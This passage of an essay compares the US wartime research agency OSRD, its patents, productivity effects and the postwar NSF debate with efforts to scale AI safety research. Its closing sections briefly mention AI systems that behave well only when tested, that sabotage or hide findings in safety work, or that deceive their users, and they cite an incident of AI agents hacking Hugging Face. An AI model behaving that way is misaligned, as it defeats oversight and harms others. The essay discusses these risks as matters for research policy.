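OSRD contractors' patents showed no loss of citations. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and they already had the government as a customer. A small company outside the programme could end up with neither a patent nor a buyer. This may be another reason why places with little OSRD work lost ground after the war, although the secrecy orders covered too few patents to explain much of it.

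Secrecy also kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. Du Pont is only one company, and others may have sold substitutes.

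The secrecy orders kept information from the public. Terms from secret patents became more common in books only from 1945, when the restrictions ended. This evidence does not show how much the secrecy hurt Germany or Japan.

Bush accepted that secrecy was necessary during the war but wanted to end most of it quickly. OSRD had kept research groups from learning about one another's work, and he reported many cases of people in different places making the same discovery. He thought foreign scientists would eventually rediscover whatever the United States kept secret, so the country would be safer if its own scientists could build on the results. He proposed that a board with equal numbers of scientists and military officers decide what to release.

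### Did the war make factories more productive?

In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2022) argued that manufacturing productivity fell. Many economists have thought instead that making enormous quantities of weapons left American factories more efficient after the war. Field studied the whole war economy, and OSRD was a tiny part of it. The agency's total spending was about half of what the Navy committed to proximity fuzes alone.

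Field's main measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and equipment does not explain:

TFP growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

The weights reflect the relative importance of labour and capital in production. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, a reply to a symposium on his book, explained how he measured each term. Output is the value that manufacturers added, adjusted for consumer prices. Labour combines the number of full-time workers with their weekly hours. Capital includes private and government-owned factories and equipment, and it grew by 6.75 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948. The table combines his estimates with those in Field (2023), *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*.

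| Period | TFP growth in manufacturing, per year |
|---|---|
| 1929–41 | 3.05% |
| 1941–44 | −3.7% |
| 1941–45 | −5.1% |
| 1941–48 | −1.4% |

By these figures, manufacturing was about 9 per cent less productive in 1948 than in 1941. If productivity had kept growing at the pre-war rate, it would have been about 24 per cent higher. Nobody knows whether such fast growth would have continued, but the 9 per cent fall does not depend on that assumption.

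The measured decline in total factor productivity (TFP) from 1941 to 1948 depends partly on how the government's wartime plants are counted. They added 8 per cent to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32 per cent in 1948, but some had been built to make weapons and may have been of little use in peacetime. Leaving out the government plants would make the decline about 0.9 percentage points a year smaller, but TFP would still fall by roughly 0.5 per cent a year.

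Field trusts the comparison between 1941 and 1948 most because the country was largely at peace in both years. By December 1941, it had spent only about 5 per cent of what it would spend on defence from 1940 to the end of the war. Figures for the years in between are less certain because 40 per cent of manufacturing in 1944 went into munitions that had no ordinary market price.

He blames the fall mainly on the sudden switch to unfamiliar products. Factories also lost time to shortages of supplies such as rubber and, on the east coast, oil. Companies hoarded materials, and efficiency was a low priority. Tuve's instruction to save time instead of money made sense for the proximity fuze, but a whole economy run that way would waste a good deal.

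The economist Robert Gordon takes the opposite view. According to *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential* (Field 2017), he argued in 2016 that the mobilization of 1942 to 1945 laid the foundations for postwar growth. He was still unconvinced by the opposing view in 2025. The best evidence for his position is that manufacturers learned by doing, so the unit cost of products such as the proximity fuze fell as they made more.

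Field answers that productivity can fall overall even while the cost of every product is falling. A factory might get steadily better at making B-24 bombers, then switch to the larger B-29 and have to start learning again. The B-29 cost about three times as much on average. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, the price of bombing capacity had not changed. If it was worth only two, the price had risen by half, and the factory's real output was a third lower than the first assumption implies. The government was the only buyer, so there was no market to determine which value was right. During the war, officials assumed that munitions prices were flat.

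Field also argues that most of the learning applied to products that factories soon stopped making. The proximity fuze fits this argument quite well, since peacetime buyers had no use for it. Penicillin is an exception, because civilians wanted it and its price kept falling after 1945. How much wartime learning survived therefore depended on how many products had peacetime buyers, and probably few weapons did.

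Other evidence points towards a wartime loss. Field's reply cites a 1946 government estimate that labour productivity in manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914, and a study finding that increases in defence spending after 1945 reduced manufacturing productivity in the first years. Field (2008), in *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth*, found that TFP in the wider private economy outside farming kept growing from 1941 to 1948, but more slowly than before or after.

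Rockoff introduced the symposium with *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, in which he called Field's book persuasive and suggested that the mobilization made Americans more confident that they could solve big problems. Field agreed that this was hard to test, and added that the same confidence may have led to the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Vietnam War.

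### How local gains can go with a national loss

Field's results are compatible with Gross and Sampat's finding that OSRD's work led to decades of faster patenting in some places, because patents count inventions, while TFP measures how much factories produce from their workers and equipment.

The patent study also compares places with one another, so it cannot detect a loss that every place shared. If every place lost 10 per cent and the heavily funded ones then gained 5 per cent, the study would show only the gain.

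The net effect also depends on how much of manufacturing each change reached. Suppose, with invented figures, that wartime research made industries with 5 per cent of manufacturing output 40 per cent more productive, while disruption made the other 95 per cent 3 per cent less productive. The gain would add 2 per cent to the total and the loss would subtract about 2.9 per cent, leaving manufacturing as a whole slightly worse off.

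Timing may explain the rest. Field's comparison ends in 1948, but much of the growth in patenting came in the 1950s and 1960s, so his figures would miss any benefits from wartime electronics that arrived then. Some evidence suggests that later military research had wider economic benefits. Gross and Sampat cite a 2022 study in which the economists Shawn Kantor and Alex Whalley estimated that Cold War spending on aerospace research had a large effect on local manufacturing. Field's evidence is therefore strong against the idea that making weapons helps growth, but much weaker against the idea that funding research does.

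### Kilgore's plan

The uneven spread of OSRD's money was controversial before the war ended. MIT, Caltech and Harvard received nearly half of it, and Gross and Sampat calculate that ten states accounted for 90 per cent of both NDRC and CMR spending. Harley Kilgore, a New Deal senator from West Virginia, thought peacetime research should not work this way.

Kilgore introduced bills in 1942, 1943 and 1945 to create a permanent science agency. According to *The National Science Foundation*, a short official history (Mazuzan, 1994), the agency would pay for both basic and applied research, include the social sciences and spread its money across the country. It would answer to elected politicians. According to an article in *The Wilson Quarterly*, Kilgore's purposes included helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to rural areas.

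He also objected to private companies owning the results of public research. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946) explained that his latest bill would make the results of federally funded research freely available. It would protect the commercial rights of companies that had contributed substantially to a development and leave existing patent law unchanged.

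### Bush's reply

Bush agreed that the government should keep funding science, but he wanted scientists to direct it. Mazuzan writes that Bush manoeuvred to have Roosevelt ask him for a report, partly to counter Kilgore. According to *A New Endless Frontier*, a think tank's account (SCSP, 2026), Bush's office helped draft Roosevelt's letter requesting it. On the day the White House released the report, Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a bill based on it.

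Bush proposed a National Research Foundation that would support scholarships, military research and basic research in universities. The President would appoint about nine members from outside the government, and they would choose the director. Bush set out five principles for the foundation. It should have stable funding over several years, be run by people who understood research, and pay outside institutions instead of operating its own laboratories. Universities should control their own research. The foundation should still answer to the President and Congress through budgets, audits and reports.

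Bush wanted inventors to normally keep ownership of their patents. The government would have a free licence for all its own purposes, which NDRC had failed to get from companies during the war. Other companies would have gained much less than under Kilgore's plan, because they would still have needed the owner's permission to use an invention in a civilian product.

Bush had no formula for sharing money among the states and expected the best scientists to receive it, though he did want to build up weaker medical schools in regions with little research. Later evidence shows that OSRD's research had lasting effects only in counties that were already leading centres. That favours Bush's approach if the aim is more invention, but the research also widened regional gaps, as Kilgore feared.

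Kilgore's allies included liberal and left-wing scientists, who wanted the President to choose the agency's director. JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* explains that they saw presidential control as the way for democratic politics to set the agency's goals. Bush feared that politicians would then choose the research.

### What Congress created

Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan in 1947, but Truman vetoed it, objecting that the proposed agency would be "divorced from control by the people". Congress took three more years to agree on another version, and in the meantime other agencies took over much of the work.

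| Agency | Start | Research it supported |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | Expanded its grants to outside researchers after 1945 | Medicine |
| Office of Naval Research | 1946 | Naval problems, and a wide range of unclassified basic science |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Took over the Manhattan Project's facilities in January 1947 | Nuclear energy and basic research, mainly in physics |
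| National Science Foundation | 1950 | Basic research and graduate training |

Truman signed the law creating the National Science Foundation (NSF) on 10 May 1950. As AEI, a think tank, points out, the NSF paid for basic research at universities, as Bush had proposed, but the President appointed its director, as Kilgore had wanted. The President also appointed its 24 part-time board members. The law required the agency to avoid "undue concentration" of its money but did not define the phrase, and it covered the social sciences only as "other sciences".

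The NSF was much smaller than the foundation Bush had planned. He had asked for $33.5 million in the first year and $122.5 million by the fifth. The law limited the NSF to $15 million a year until 1953, and Congress gave it $3.5 million for 1952, its first full year of operation. By then other agencies were paying for most basic research, and the country was fighting in Korea.

The NSF's first director, Alan Waterman, came from the Office of Naval Research and brought several colleagues with him. The NSF gave grants for projects that scientists proposed, instead of using contracts as OSRD had. Most of its early awards went to a few universities, and critics complained about the geographical imbalance, much as Kilgore had. In 1979 the NSF started a programme to build up research in states that received little of its money, according to the foreword to the 2020 edition of Bush's report.

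## Whether AI safety research could be mobilized the same way

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many researchers in the field work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers and donors want to bring large numbers of scientists into the field quickly, and some of them cite Bush or the Manhattan Project as the model.

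Bush gave mixed advice on copying OSRD. He called its administration a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings", but did not say which ones. In his 1945 report to Truman, he warned against carrying wartime methods into the very different conditions of peace. Gross and Sampat therefore tried to work out which modern problems OSRD's methods would suit.

### Which problems resemble OSRD's

Gross and Sampat define a crisis as a large, urgent problem that will be hard to contain unless people act quickly. They admit the label is subjective. Worries about cancer, communism and economic competitiveness changed American research policy after the war, while malaria, poverty and climate change did not.

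They asked six questions about the Manhattan Project, the Apollo Moon programme, OSRD as a whole, climate change and COVID-19. They did not consider AI, so the last column applies their questions to AI safety.

| | Manhattan Project and Apollo | OSRD | Climate change | COVID-19 | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one specific technical solution? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Who has to use the results? | One customer | Many users within the military | Many users | Many users | A few AI companies, then their many customers |
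| Does co-ordination with other agencies and countries help? | Not much | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must users change how they work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do private companies have a large part in putting results into use? | No | No | Yes | In some areas | Yes |
| How much existing equipment must users replace? | Little | Little | A great deal | Little | Little |

Gross and Sampat start from a 2010 article by David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin, who think the Manhattan Project is a poor model for climate research. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each had one goal and one customer, the government. New energy technology has to suit a huge number of households and companies, which would have to scrap equipment they already own. Gross and Sampat agree, but think OSRD as a whole is a closer match because it had many goals and many users.

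Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, took the Manhattan Project as its model. The government backed several vaccines at once and paid for factories before the trials had finished, and the country got vaccines quickly. But Gross and Sampat point out that nobody ran a similar effort for tests, treatments, contact tracing or safety in schools. Scientists crowded into some questions and neglected others, and no agency sorted good evidence from bad. An agency like OSRD might have steered scientists to the neglected questions and sorted the evidence, though it would have faced a more divided country than OSRD did.

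AI safety also involves many problems at once, such as stopping criminals from misusing AI, protecting the most powerful systems from theft, and keeping AI agents from deceiving the people they work for. In this respect it looks more like OSRD's job than the Manhattan Project's. The clearest difference from OSRD is that private companies would have to put most of the results into practice. They replace their models often, so they have little invested in old equipment, but they would have to change how they train and release new models.

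### The size of the field

One 2025 estimate put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The estimate counts people at organizations known for AI safety, so it misses many university researchers who study the same problems. The Rad Lab alone had nearly 4,000 staff at its peak, including support staff.

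It also counted only about 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. In her March column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of a combined workforce of more than 11,000, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Her definition of a safety job is unclear. Replacing the 105 with her figure would raise the total for the whole field to roughly 1,370, before allowing for any growth elsewhere since 2025.

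The field looks larger when measured by research papers. A 2026 count used a language model to sort the papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences. It found 9 AI safety papers in 2019 (0.3 per cent of the total) and 999 in 2026 (8.3 per cent), with one of that year's conferences still to come. Only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with full text available had a link to a known safety organization or funder. The head counts probably leave out most of the researchers behind the others, though many of them may work on safety only part of the time.

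According to the 2025 estimate, the number of technical staff had grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2010. At that rate, a staff of 600 would take ten years to reach 4,000. The Rad Lab grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 staff in less than five years.

Funding has grown much faster than staff. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone.

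OSRD spent more than $9 billion in 2022 prices, or about $1.5 billion a year over six years. Coefficient Giving, a single private funder, is now committing money at about two-thirds of that rate, although OSRD engaged tens of thousands of scientists. This comparison somewhat overstates today's spending because some of Coefficient Giving's grants cover two or three years.

### Urgency

Coefficient Giving is expanding so quickly partly because many experts now expect AI to transform society sooner than they previously thought, perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI safety grants shares this view but is uncertain about the dates. The public sees AI as less urgent. In a Yale poll in the spring of 2026, voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues, far below the cost of living, although most Americans tell pollsters they want safety rules for it.

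OSRD did not need public agreement to begin. In June 1940 the war still seemed distant to most Americans, and Bush needed only to persuade Roosevelt and a few leading scientists. But nobody doubted that Germany was defeating France, and Americans disagreed mainly about whether they would have to fight. Experts today disagree about whether the worst dangers from AI are real. A physicist in 1940 could read about the danger in a newspaper, but a mathematician considering a move to AI safety has to rely largely on forecasts.

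The war was also temporary, and Gross and Sampat think it is easier to build support for a crisis programme that will end. Scientists could take leave from their universities and expect to go back, and Congress could expect the spending to stop. AI safety work has no obvious end, because companies keep building more capable systems and each may need new safeguards.

### Science that is ready to use

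Conant wanted wartime scientists to use the knowledge they already had, and the OSRD programmes that helped during most of the war started from something that worked on a small scale. Some AI safety methods already work on a small scale. Researchers can attack a model to find ways around its safeguards, or monitor an AI agent and stop it when it breaks a rule. More people and money could probably improve these methods fairly quickly, much as the Rad Lab improved radar once it had the magnetron.

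Methods that will still work on much more capable systems are harder to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, warns in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that what works on today's models may fail on later ones.

The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit, come from cryptography and other fields, and they think AI safety still lacks basic definitions. RESI aims to state exactly what a safe system must do, then find designs whose guarantees people can analyse before anyone uses the system. The founders point out that testing can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. If they are right, this part of AI safety is closer to where fission research was in 1939 than to where radar was in 1941, and a wartime programme might spend a great deal before it had anything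 to develop.

A central agency could still help by spreading researchers across the problems. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 in the 2026 count, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only nine were about control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Much work on control appears outside the conferences, so the real gap is probably smaller. It still resembles the pattern that Gross and Sampat saw in COVID-19 research, where some problems drew many researchers and others drew few or none.

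### A customer who can judge the results

The armed forces told OSRD what they needed and then tested what it developed. The Navy could fire a batch of fuzes and count how many went off, and the Army could compare a radar set's readings with an aircraft's true position. Officers sometimes ran bad tests or clung to old equipment, but they and the scientists mostly agreed on what counted as success.

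The nearest equivalent for AI safety is a company that builds AI. It can check whether a model refuses a dangerous request today, but it cannot easily check how the model will behave in situations nobody has thought of. A capable model might also behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested, and the most serious failures may be too rare or too dangerous to produce on purpose.

The company also has a commercial interest in the answer. If a test shows that a model is unsafe, the company may have to delay a product while its competitors sell theirs. The Navy had no comparable reason to accept a bad fuze, since its own sailors would have died. Independent testers such as AISI can judge more impartially, but they don't decide which methods the companies use.

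### Researchers close to the problem

In 1940 NDRC had to survey the country's universities to find suitable people. Gross and Sampat point out that the United States now has nearly 300 active research universities and thousands of firms that can do research, up from dozens of universities and hundreds of firms then. Many machine-learning researchers already use the tools that AI safety requires, so they would have less to learn than nuclear physicists did when they turned to radar.

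Many researchers are willing to work on AI safety. The Alignment Project, which AISI runs, opened in July 2025 and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's staff invited 101 applicants to submit full applications, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and then funded 60. The project's total budget has reached £27 million.

The grants also show that some researchers are willing to work far from their usual fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, is working with Surya Ganguli on a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, so that researchers could more easily predict what kind of model it will produce.

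Experienced supervisors are much scarcer than applicants. Training programmes expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than the whole field employed in 2025. *Industrializing a small field* (2026) summarizes Boyd Kane's argument that these programmes reject more than 95 per cent of qualified applicants because they cannot find enough mentors. The Rad Lab eased the same problem by hiring professors who brought their own students. An AI safety group that hires a professor and five of their students likewise gets a working team, whereas a training programme has to find a supervisor for each student.

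Many of the people best placed to do AI safety research are employed by the companies building the systems. In 1940 NDRC asked firms to lend their best researchers to work on military problems. A modern equivalent would ask AI companies to move people from developing their most profitable products to looking for faults in them. If the four companies Olson counted moved a tenth of their staff to safety, they would add about 1,100 safety researchers, as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. No outside funder could quickly add that many, and the companies can make the decision on their own.

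Physicists in 1942 also had little ordinary work to return to, whereas machine learning is booming and companies pay senior researchers far more than universities do. Myers's finding that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topic therefore applies better to AI safety than to OSRD. He estimated that a modest move within biomedicine takes about $1 million per scientist per year. If that figure carried over to AI, which is uncertain, $1 billion would move about 1,000 people for a year. Researchers who already want to switch, as many of the Alignment Project's applicants probably did, would cost much less to move.

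### One funder with authority

Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety funding more than any one private foundation dominated American science before the war. It can also move quickly, since a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. In September 2026 it described a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had won the Fields Medal that summer, set up an institute. The grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. In 1941 Bush took about five weeks to authorize Pauling's second oxygen meter, though urgent projects went faster.

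It also makes some grants in stages, much as OSRD did with its short contracts. In 2026 it awarded $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new alignment laboratory led by Geoffrey Irving. According to NeuronFeed, Resolution will receive $52 million of this only if it meets conditions on hiring and computing power.

Coefficient Giving can offer money, but as a private donor it cannot make a company share its data, lend its staff or adopt a safer way of training a model. Bush reported to the President, and his staff could argue with draft boards, obtain scarce materials and arrange trials on warships. The Navy could then order its ships to use the result.

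AISI has some of the standing of a government agency, but far less money than Coefficient Giving. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the project, £27 million is about $36 million, less than 4 per cent of what the foundation expects to commit in 2026. To create an OSRD for AI, a government would need a budget as large as the foundation's and legal powers that neither organization has.

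### Shared purpose

During the war, firms competed for contracts and patents but wanted the same side to win. Even so, drug companies shared only some of their penicillin results. AI companies have less reason to share, since they are competing to build the technology that safety researchers worry about. The United States and Britain could exchange radar secrets because they had a common enemy, but governments see one another as rivals in AI.

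There is some co-operation through the Alignment Project, which is supported by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced that the company would give $7.5 million, about a fifth of the project's budget, and stated that no single organization could make sure that highly capable AI is safe and benefits everyone. The gift helps independent researchers but doesn't commit OpenAI to anything regarding its own models.

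Scientists can also have ties to both AI companies and the institutes that study AI's risks. Tsimerman will be scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which plans to develop ways of measuring those risks. After winning the medal, he took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI (Hemmadi 2026). OSRD's leaders had similar ties. Compton ran MIT while NDRC paid it to house the Rad Lab, which raised questions about favouritism. But MIT did not make the weapons that radar was meant to find, whereas OpenAI makes the kind of technology whose risks the institute plans to measure.

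### Proposals and objections

In a May 2023 Politico article, the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He wanted the government to bring the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules, and to build its own secure data centres. His proposal addresses the lack of authority, which money alone cannot fix.

The objections that Mowery, Nelson and Martin raised about climate research apply more to the name of Hammond's proposal than to its contents. Nobody can describe a single device that would make AI safe, the way physicists could describe a bomb, and the government would not be the only user of the results. The Manhattan Project's scientists also controlled the dangerous technology they were studying, whereas a safety project would have to work on systems that other people were building and selling, unless the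 government took control of those too. Hammond's proposal, with several companies and many problems under one co-ordinator, is closer to OSRD.

*Industrializing a small field*, published in August 2026, draws a different lesson from the war, about recruitment. It contrasts "pull", in which a funder invites applications on its website, with "push", in which a funder decides what research it needs and approaches the people best able to do it. Its example is the problem of checking whether a country or company is keeping an agreement about AI. Researchers on this problem have borrowed a model from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied opponents that cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. The essay found no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered the two cryptographers money to continue.

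The essay draws its historical evidence from the atomic programme. Briggs locked the British findings on the bomb in his safe without showing them to his committee, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to press the case in person. The essay also credits Bush, who got Roosevelt's support and then recruited a few senior scientists who could bring in the rest.

OSRD's record mostly supports this advice. NDRC looked for people instead of waiting for them, and Lawrence persuaded physicists to join a laboratory whose purpose he could not reveal. But CMR relied on proposals from researchers and still got useful work on malaria and penicillin, so pull can succeed when researchers already understand the problem. Push also worked so well in 1940 partly because of the war, which no funder can reproduce. A funder can still copy the personal approach and offer a whole research group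 the staff, equipment and overheads it would need to switch.

Funders had begun to do this by September 2026. Besides its quick grant to Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving started *Project Tailwind*, a search for people to found ambitious safety organizations, because it thinks nobody is responsible for some basic problems. It particularly wants founders from the AI companies. The Alignment Project had also funded several cryptographers, although the essay found only one grant explicitly about verification.

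Other people argued in 2026 that the field could not yet absorb billions of dollars in research money because it employs at most a few thousand people and has only a few dozen who can judge grant applications. Some wanted donors to train more people to assess grants and to spend much of the money on publicity, elections and lobbying, which can use large sums at once. They also argued that safety methods will make little difference unless the law requires companies to use them.

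Coefficient Giving's experience partly supports the argument about capacity, since it reports that staff time is the main limit on doing more. By one estimate, it has about 70 people working on AI safety, so each would handle about $14 million in 2026. OSRD had up to 850 full-time employees and spent $142.5 million in 1942–43, or about $2.4 billion in 2022 prices. That is less than $3 million per employee, without counting the scientists who served OSRD part-time. Coefficient Giving needs fewer people because it does not run field trials or help factories start production, but the gap is still large.

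The same organization has nevertheless found uses for far more money than it did in 2025. It encourages groups to spend more on computing power and on salaries that compete with the companies', neither of which requires more researchers in the field. For example, its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that had about ten safety researchers in the 2025 estimate. How much useful research such a grant buys will not be clear for some time. OSRD's managers could renew or drop a project after six months, which made it safer to spend quickly.

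### AI systems as researchers

OSRD recruited on the assumption that only people could do research, but AI systems can now do some of it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Tsimerman had tried to solve. Hemmadi quotes him calling the result "a really impressive piece of work". Resolution plans to use AI for what it calls "semiautomated alignment theory", in which people and AI systems share the research.

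A laboratory can assign a thousand copies of an AI system to a neglected problem and move them to another the same day. The system has no university post to leave or career to protect, and it needs no personal recommendation. If AI can do most of the research, the shortage of scientists that limited OSRD and the difficulty of persuading them to change subjects matter much less.

People still have to check the work. Suppose that checking takes a share *c* of the time a project would need without AI, and that AI does the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by:

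1 ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ *s*)

The figures below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Share of the project that people must check | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |

If people must spend a fifth of the project's original time checking the AI's work, even an infinitely fast AI would make the project only five times faster. Experienced researchers, who are already scarce, would probably do most of that checking. A programme that relied on AI would therefore need fewer newcomers than OSRD did, but it would depend more on people who can judge research well.

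Some kinds of research need more checking than others. If a mathematical proof is written in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step, and people have to check only that the theorem matches what they meant. RESI's approach would suit AI researchers because it turns vague aims into exact statements, whose proofs a computer can check. But choosing the right statement is the hard part, and a perfect proof about the wrong definition of safety would be no use. An experiment on a model's behaviour is harder to check, since someone has to decide whether the test was realistic and whether the result will hold for the next model.

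AI systems could also check one another. LawZero, a non-profit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an Alignment Project grant for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, the checker, tests them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning, and the researchers train the checker to have as few goals of its own as possible. The system reduces the work for people only if they can trust the checker.

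Using AI systems for safety research poses a particular difficulty, because the systems may have the faults they are looking for. An AI system that did not share its developers' aims could deliberately do poor safety work or hide a problem it found. AI agents have already acted against the interests of others. Coefficient Giving refers to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over several days.

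Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Parallel attempts raise the chance of success only if one can succeed where another fails, so a thousand copies that share a wrong assumption may be little more likely to succeed than one. A laboratory could reduce this risk by using models from different companies and keeping people on some of the projects.

Using AI as labour also moves the shortage from scientists to computing power and access to the best models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, many researchers outside the industry cannot do advanced safety research because large models are so expensive to run. The center, a non-profit research organization, lends them time on 80 specialized chips, a tiny number compared with what an AI company uses. When penicillin plants faced a similar shortage of steel tanks and pumps, the War Production Board gave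 them priority. A government could in principle reserve computing power for safety research in the same way.

The companies can use the same AI systems to make their next models more capable. If AI speeds up both kinds of work fivefold, safety researchers will get five times as much done in a year but also face new models five times as often. OSRD's scientists could gain on Germany because Germany could not use the Rad Lab. Safety researchers will gain on the companies' new models only if AI helps safety research more than it helps model development, or if the companies give safety a larger share of the computing power.
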